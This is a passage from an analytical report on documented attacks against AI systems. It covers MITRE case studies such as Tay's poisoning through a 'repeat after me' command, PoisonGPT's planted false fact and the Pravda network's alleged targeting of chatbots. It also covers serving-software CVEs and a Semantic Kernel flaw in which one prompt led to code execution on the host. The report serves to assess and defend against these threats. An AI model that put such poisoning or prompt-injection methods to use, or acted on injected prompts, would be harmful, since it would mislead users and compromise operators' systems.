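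The largest loss on record, estimated at almost $1 billion, is also the hardest to believe. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack that cost users of Ray this amount. Ray is software that spreads AI workloads over many computers, and it accepted jobs without checking whether the sender was authorised. Its developers disputed whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not check for it. Over seven months, unknown attackers stole data and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

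$1 billion would pay for about 98,000 accelerators running continuously for seven months at $2 an hour each. It seems unlikely that so many were mining cryptocurrency unnoticed. The estimate may include the value of every machine the attackers could have used, which would be much higher than the extra amount victims paid.

### Tay and other cases of eroded integrity

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Groups of users had bombarded it with racist and offensive messages. Many used a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay say whatever they typed. According to MITRE, these messages skewed the data that Tay learned from, and it began to produce similar language unprompted in conversations with other people. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

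The attribution is fairly firm because the messages were public. How much Tay learned from them is less clear. A chatbot that repeats an insult on command is following a badly designed instruction, and its model may not have changed. Without Microsoft's records, outsiders can't distinguish these replies from those caused by poisoned data.

MITRE files five of the first 61 case studies under Erode AI Model Integrity:

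| Case | What happened | Reported damage to a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Translation services | Researchers built copies of commercial translators and used them to find inputs that produced wrong words, vulgar language or missing sentences | Errors on those inputs |
| Clearview AI | A misconfigured server let a security researcher reach the face-recognition company's private code | None |
| Tay | Users fed the chatbot offensive messages | Offensive replies to other users |
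| PoisonGPT | Researchers planted a false fact in an openly released language model and published it under a nearly identical name | None |
| Web-scale training data | Researchers bought expired web addresses that a large dataset still pointed to | None |

Tay is the only case in which hostile users clearly damaged a product in public use. In the Clearview case, MITRE says only that an intruder could have compromised future versions of the software. MITRE's "Realized" label for this technique therefore appears to be based mainly on one incident from 2016.

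The two remaining exercises show how such damage might go unnoticed. PoisonGPT's output named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, but its score on ToxiGen, a standard test, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so it was unlikely to reveal an error about space travel. The researchers who bought the expired addresses could have replaced the files there with poisoned ones, but they only counted the requests, which showed that people were still downloading the dataset.

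MITRE also records an incident in which someone uploaded altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a platform where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies' detectors then began to label the copies as ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. MITRE lists this under Training Data Poisoning but not under eroded integrity. It is arguably a better example of eroded integrity than the Clearview case, because real detectors started making mistakes.

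Researchers at Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of them. The packages contained 1,453 different AI models. An attacker could have replaced a model with a less accurate one under the same name, and an automated system might have installed it. The researchers showed that this was possible but did not show that anyone had done it.

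### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In 2024, Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, linked the network to a web company in Crimea. Few people seem to read the sites, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems, which might collect the articles as training data or find them in a web search.

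NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in an audit published in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Some questions were neutral, others assumed the claim was true, and others asked for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their replies and debunked them in about 48%. Most of the remaining replies gave no answer.

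In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) argued instead that chatbots were filling gaps in the available information when they referred to the Pravda network, and that this was not good evidence of successful manipulation. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references were more common on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered.

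The two percentages come from different questions and chatbots, so they do not directly contradict each other. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and included leading questions, so its figure is closer to a stress-test result than to the error rate an ordinary user would see. Neither percentage shows how the false claims reached the chatbots. If a chatbot repeats a claim only when it can search the web, the cause is probably a retrieved page, and blocking the site would fix it. If it still repeats the claim with search switched off, the claim may have come from its training data, though not necessarily from Pravda.

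The dispute is partly about what counts as corruption. The network's operators may well want to influence chatbots, but that doesn't show they succeeded. A user who receives a false answer drawn from a Pravda page has been misled even if nobody planned it. Calling this erosion of model integrity should rest on evidence both that the operators targeted AI systems and that the network made chatbots' answers worse. The audits provide some evidence about the answers but don't compare them with what chatbots would have said without the network.

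### Flaws in the software that runs models

Security researchers report software flaws to CVE, a public catalogue run by MITRE in which each flaw has a number. Several of the flaws are in programs that run models, and many of these are ordinary programming errors.

In 2025, the developers of the serving program vLLM fixed a flaw in how it handled HTTP headers, the lines of administrative information at the start of a web request. The program did not limit their size, so a single request with an enormous header could use up the server's memory. The attacker did not need an account, and the request did not have to reach the model. Another flaw was a slow regular expression, of the kind described earlier, in the code that looks for tool calls in a model's reply.

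Other serving programs have had similar problems. In Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers, a malformed model file could make the program divide by zero and crash. In NVIDIA's Triton, a very large model file could overflow an internal variable. To exploit either flaw, an attacker had to get the server to load a file, which a stranger could not do on a well-configured endpoint.

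Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the impact of a flaw that affects only the vulnerable program is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If the impact is above zero, the scorer adds up to 3.89 points according to how easy the flaw is to exploit, then rounds up to one decimal place. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet shut down a server, but not read or change anything, has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60 and a score of 7.5.

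| Effect of a flaw that is easy to exploit remotely | Attacker needs an ordinary account | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High loss of availability | No | 7.5 |
| High loss of availability | Yes | 6.5 |
| Low loss of availability | No | 5.3 |
| High loss of all three properties | No | 9.8 |

The vLLM header flaw scored 7.5. The regular-expression flaw scored lower, at 6.5, because the attacker needed access to the service. A complete loss of availability counts as much as a complete loss of confidentiality, but either loss alone scores below 9.0, where the top category starts.

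The CVSS scale fits some harms to AI systems poorly. A flaw that multiplied the victim's bill without slowing the service or exposing any data would score zero, because its impact would be rated as zero. It's also unclear how to score an attack that makes replies take ten times as long. CVSS normally treats reduced performance as a low loss, but that delay could make a voice assistant unusable.

Some recent flaws do depend on a model. In May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described one in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. A prompt could make the model pass text to a search tool, which ran part of that text as code. According to MITRE, a single prompt was enough to take control of the host computer. The attack went through the model, but running untrusted text as code is an old programming mistake. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

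Most of the attacks tested in laboratories would be difficult to record as CVE entries. An entry normally describes a fault in a particular product, which a developer can repair in a new version. When a reasoning model writes 50,000 tokens about a difficult puzzle, the serving software may be working as intended. A search of the catalogue can therefore turn up many crashes caused by bad files and few, if any, attacks that rely on long replies, even if both happen in practice.

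### Attacks that leave no record

Status pages are a poor source for counting attacks. Providers have little reason to publicly investigate every slowdown, and a short attack may appear only as "degraded performance". A company may also prefer to blame an attacker when its own capacity planning was at fault. These biases work in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether public statements overstate or understate the number of attacks on large providers.

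Underreporting seems more likely among small companies. Someone billed $3,000 for the use of a stolen key will probably cancel the key and ask for a refund without telling anyone else. A company that runs its own model on a few chips may just restart the server when it fails. If the company doesn't record tokens per request, it can't tell later whether a prompt that required a lot of computation caused the failure.

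Declines in accuracy are even easier to miss. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the accidental faults described earlier, even with full access to its own systems. An attacker who deliberately caused a similar decline would have good reason to keep it small, and the victim might blame a bad update.

Colter and colleagues describe a scheme that MITRE launched in September 2024 to improve the record of AI incidents by letting trusted organisations exchange anonymised reports. Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, but it also prevents the public from using the scheme to count attacks or check who was responsible.

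The published case studies can't replace such a count, because MITRE chooses them to illustrate techniques and includes many exercises by researchers, who tend to study new attacks. Two denial-of-service cases out of 61 therefore don't show that 3% of attacks on AI systems are denial of service. The absence of cost-harvesting cases is equally hard to interpret. Criminals may find it more profitable to sell stolen access than to run up a stranger's bill, or victims may not have recognised the attacks.
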